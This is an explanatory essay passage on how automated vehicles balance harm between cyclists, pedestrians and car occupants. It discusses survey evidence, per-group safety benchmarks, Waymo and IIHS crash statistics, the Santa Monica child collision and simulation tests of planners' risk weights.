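These interviews cover considerations that trolley cases leave out, such as lateness and the law, but they give little evidence about weights because the opposite lane is empty, so the car can give the cyclist more room without endangering anyone in another vehicle. Suryana and colleagues also group equal treatment and protection of vulnerable road users under fairness. Both aims are compatible with an expected-harm rule, and they conflict only when protecting a cyclist means more total harm to others.

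### What public preferences can justify

Surveys can show which rules people would accept, and a rule that most people reject is unlikely to last. They can also reveal objections that designers have missed. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgements of a representative sample. People would give these judgements before knowing which situation they will face, so self-interest should distort the judgements less than it distorts decisions behind the wheel.

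Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority can favour something immoral. The sample matters too. In Krügel and Uhl's survey, 93% of participants had a driving licence and nobody was under 18 or over 69. A vote among such a group would underrepresent children, very old people and others who can't drive, who depend most on how cars treat pedestrians. Estimating how likely a cyclist is to be injured at 40 km/h requires crash data rather than a vote.

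People may prefer to spare pedestrians only because they believe pedestrians are easier to injure, so this preference isn't enough to justify a vulnerability weight. A better survey would give both parties the same overall risk of serious injury. Participants could choose whether to protect a cyclist with a 0.1% chance of a collision and a 30% chance of serious injury if one happens, or a car occupant with a 1.5% chance of a collision and a 2% chance of serious injury if one happens. Each faces a 0.03% risk. If participants understood this and still protected the cyclist, their answers would support an extra weight, though researchers would also have to ask why, since some might favour the cyclist for posing less danger to others.

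## Checking who is harmed on real roads

Regulators can also judge a fleet by the injuries that occur around it, whatever decision rule its software follows. Bonnefon and colleagues write in their Recommendation 1 that automated vehicles must not increase physical harm overall, and that no category of road user may face more harm than it would under a suitable benchmark of conventional driving.

Let F_g be the harm to group g in crashes involving the fleet, and B_g the harm to the same group if human drivers had covered the same miles. The second condition is:

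F_g ≤ B_g, for every group g

If the groups cover everybody, the first condition follows from the second, because a total can't rise unless at least one of its parts does. A regulator therefore has to check each group separately, which requires a good estimate of B_g.

### Why a lower total is not enough

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against relying on net counts of lives saved. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the US becomes automated overnight. Road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would reject such a fleet despite the lives saved, and would be right to.

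In this example, the victims are children and the cars break the law, so a reader might object only to the lawbreaking. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote a simpler case from Goodall, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They say the public is unlikely to accept such a transfer of risk. That prediction doesn't show that the transfer is wrong, so a moral objection needs another basis, such as the fact that the extra pedestrians who die may gain nothing from the safer cars.

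A vulnerability weight could express the objection, but Koopman thinks a single weighted score is the wrong approach. In Goodall's case, a pedestrian's death would have to count more than ten times as much as an occupant's for the fleet to score worse than human drivers. Koopman prefers a set of separate requirements, including that no identifiable group faces a substantive increase in risk. Saving more occupants would not make up for breaking that requirement, which in this respect works like a planner's limit on each person's risk.

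The result depends on how finely the regulator divides people into groups. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, the elderly, people with sensory impairments and people with darker skin, among others. If a regulator tested 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, about one would look worse off by chance even if the fleet drove exactly as people do. Under a strict rule, one extra death in a tiny group would also be enough to block a fleet that saved thousands of lives. The word "substantive" leaves room for judgement, but the regulator should choose the groups and the margin before seeing the results.

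### A benchmark for the same streets

The usual measure is the number of injury crashes per million vehicle miles, counted separately for crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other groups. Dividing by miles makes sense for estimating what happens when an automated car replaces a human-driven one. But if robotaxis also add traffic, total harm can rise even while harm per mile falls.

Crash rates differ greatly between roads. Koopman and Widen report that Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate of its safest. Waymo therefore counts human crashes in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by the miles its own cars drive there. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

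The choice of benchmark driver also matters, because an average human driver is sometimes drunk or distracted and may be in an old car without automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen warn of a "risk subsidy", in which emergency braking prevents many crashes and poor automated driving adds some back. The fleet can then be safer than the average car even though its software drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. An average benchmark can therefore show that a fleet improves on today's traffic without showing that it drives as safely as it should.

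NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides the police-reported crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The estimate is national and covers all injury crashes, so it may be wrong for cyclists in a particular city.

Campolettano and other researchers at Waymo have used dashcam recordings from human-driven cars to set a baseline for pedestrian and cyclist injuries in dense US cities. The recordings include minor collisions that nobody reports to the police. Researchers can estimate the impact speed from the footage and apply an injury risk function to it. But people who buy dashcams may not drive like everyone else, and a forward-facing camera can miss a cyclist who hits the side of the car.

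A mismatch of units can distort the comparison between groups. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, and the average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles. If an analyst compared Waymo's figures with the number of crashes involving human drivers, the benchmark for collisions between cars would be far too low. The benchmark for pedestrians would hardly change, because most pedestrian crashes involve a single vehicle. The fleet would then wrongly appear to favour pedestrians over people in cars.

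### How many miles a rare injury needs

A fleet with no deaths could have been lucky. By a standard rule of thumb, if there have been no deaths in n miles, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n deaths per mile, at 95% confidence. Koopman and Widen put the US average at one death per 74 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 222 million miles without a death to show that it was safer.

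The requirement is much greater for vulnerable road users alone. They make up about a fifth of US road deaths, or one death per 370 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles without killing any of them. Injuries of any severity are far more common. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a pedestrian injury crash about every 2.9 million miles, so about 9 million miles without one would be enough.

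Developers also change their software long before a fleet has driven a billion miles. Koopman points out that any update can make past results a poor guide to future ones. A company that changed its vulnerability weight last month would have almost no crash data on the new version.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes the number of crashes with an injury, regardless of fault, alongside the number it would expect from human drivers:

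| Crashes with an injury, by type | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts with the exact Poisson method, which is standard for rare events, and do not account for uncertainty in the benchmark. All three lie well above zero, so the fleet meets Recommendation 1 for these groups on Waymo's benchmark. This conclusion does not depend on the correction for unreported crashes, since the reductions would be about 89%, 80% and 73% without it.

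The figures also don't show the concentration of harm that Koopman fears. Crashes with vulnerable road users make up about 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 20% in the benchmark. Injury crashes with vulnerable road users were 88% below the benchmark, while all others were 81% below it. Rear-end collisions showed the smallest improvement. If hard braking for pedestrians were shifting harm to people in the cars behind, it would probably appear there, but Waymo still had only 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169.

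The method behind these figures comes from Waymo's researchers, who applied it to 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. Between Waymo's figures for December 2025 and those for June 2026, the fleet's total rose by about 100 million miles, while the count of injury crashes rose by only two for each of the three groups of vulnerable road users.

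The table counts a bruised knee and a death each as one injury crash, so it doesn't show how severe the harm was. Waymo does report crashes involving serious injuries and deaths for all road users together, about 3 against an expected 58, but it doesn't separate pedestrians, cyclists and occupants. The figures also combine children with adults, so a fleet could pass every test in the table and still be worse than human drivers for children.

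### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's record for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read company reports of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This deals with the under-reporting of human drivers' minor crashes by removing minor robotaxi incidents instead of adding human ones.

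Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results for vulnerable road users are much less certain:

| Crashes involving | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclists | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Motorcyclists | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 2.81 |

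Waymo's crash rate for cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but the data are compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes to almost four times as many. A regulator should not treat this as proof that cyclists are no worse off. To show that the fleet meets Recommendation 1, even the upper end of that range would have to be below the human rate.

Much of the gap between the two analyses comes from their different benchmarks for human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, human drivers hit cyclists 0.05 times per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 0.24 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used data from whole urban areas and did not adjust for the streets Waymo's cars use most. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Such streets probably have more people walking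 and cycling, so the lower benchmark is likely unfair to Waymo.

At that lower benchmark, human drivers would have about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists over Waymo's latest mileage. This is a rough but demanding comparison. Waymo's 7 pedestrian crashes are still clearly fewer. Its 9 cyclist and 8 motorcycle crashes are fewer too, but chance could explain the difference. The evidence of a benefit is strong for pedestrians, but for cyclists and motorcyclists it depends on adjusting correctly for which streets the cars drive on, even though Waymo calls its overall data "unequivocal".

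Empty cars complicate comparisons with vehicle occupants. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Empty cars reduce injuries to occupants even if the driving is no better, but they don't make pedestrians any safer. The 81% fall in other injury crashes therefore probably overstates how much better the cars drive around other vehicles.

No similar test exists for other operators. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox. But according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so these counts can't be converted into crash rates.

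### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a queue of five vehicles beside the car's path during morning drop-off. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, went round its front and ran into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

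Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports that Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's quick reaction greatly reduced the danger to the child.

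But the comparison appears to start both drivers at the same speed, so it tests reactions and leaves out the decision to approach at 17 mph. The effect of a lower speed is easy to estimate. Braking at a deceleration a over a distance d lowers the square of the speed by 2ad:

v_impact² = v_approach² − 2ad

Braking lowered the square of the car's speed in mph by at least 17² − 6², or 253. At 15 mph, the square is only 225, so a car braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. This shows that 2 mph could matter as much as a fast reaction. It doesn't prove that 15 mph would have prevented the collision, because the speeds are approximate and a slower car would have been further back when she ran out.

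Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, in the 15 mph zone. This is plausible, because at 17 mph the car would have covered the 40 feet from the zone in about 1.6 seconds. But it had recently turned left from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating when it left the zone.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation five days after the collision. According to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It will also examine how the software is meant to behave around schools and how the car responded after the impact. NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its account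 in March. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

The case for a lower speed seems strong. The queue of cars, the other children and a crossing guard were signs that a child might run out. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph for 100 metres would have added about five and a half seconds, and there was no passenger to delay. In Waymo's favour, the car was already 8 mph below the limit where it hit her.

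A vulnerability weight would have made no difference until the car detected the girl. Before then, the car needed to allow for a child it couldn't see. The expected-harm rule already supports slowing down if the planner includes people who might be hidden behind parked vehicles.

### Danger that leaves no injuries

Injury counts also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts no one. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo had properly fixed a fault that let its cars pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the software remedy.

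A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing adds nothing to the injury figures. But such violations endanger children almost exclusively, so a regulator should count them separately. They are also more frequent than injuries, so counting them can reveal a problem after far fewer miles.

### Why good results don't reveal the rule

Waymo's low injury rates for vulnerable road users do not show that its software gives extra weight to harming them, because better sensors, lower speeds and accurate injury estimates would all protect pedestrians and cyclists without that weighting.

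In the earlier example with five people in the other car, a planner with a weight of 1.6 on the cyclist takes position B and seriously injures about 120 cyclists over a million passes. Suppose another fleet uses no weight, so its planner takes position A, but has better sensors that cut every collision probability by 60%. The number of seriously injured cyclists then falls from 300 to the same 120. The first fleet injures 300 car occupants and the second injures 40, but a regulator who sees only one fleet's results doesn't know how many injuries the other rule would have caused.

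Disclosure would help if the company listed its harm estimates separately from any multipliers. The disclosure should also include discounts for responsibility, limits on individual risk and assumptions about hidden pedestrians, since these can change who bears the risk. A regulator can demand internal information. In its earlier school bus investigation, NHTSA sent Waymo an information request that defined the company to include people involved in designing, testing and evaluating the driving system.

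Controlled simulation can test what the software actually does. The tester places the car between a cyclist and another vehicle, keeps travel time and comfort the same for both positions, and gradually changes the risks until the car switches sides. At that point:

w = increase in the occupants' total risk / reduction in the cyclist's risk

If the car accepts up to 0.000288 of extra risk to its occupants to lower the cyclist's risk by 0.00018, it implicitly weights the cyclist's risk 1.6 times as heavily as the occupants'. Testers could repeat the test with a motorcyclist to see whether the software responds to vulnerability or to how little threat a road user poses, and with children and adults to see whether it uses age.

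The test measures the weight relative to the tester's own injury estimates, so the regulator needs the company's estimates to tell whether the car gives extra weight to a cyclist's injury or overestimates the chance of it. Some planners learn their behaviour from data and may contain no explicit estimate or weight to disclose. Simulation can still show how much risk these planners shift from one group to another, but not why.
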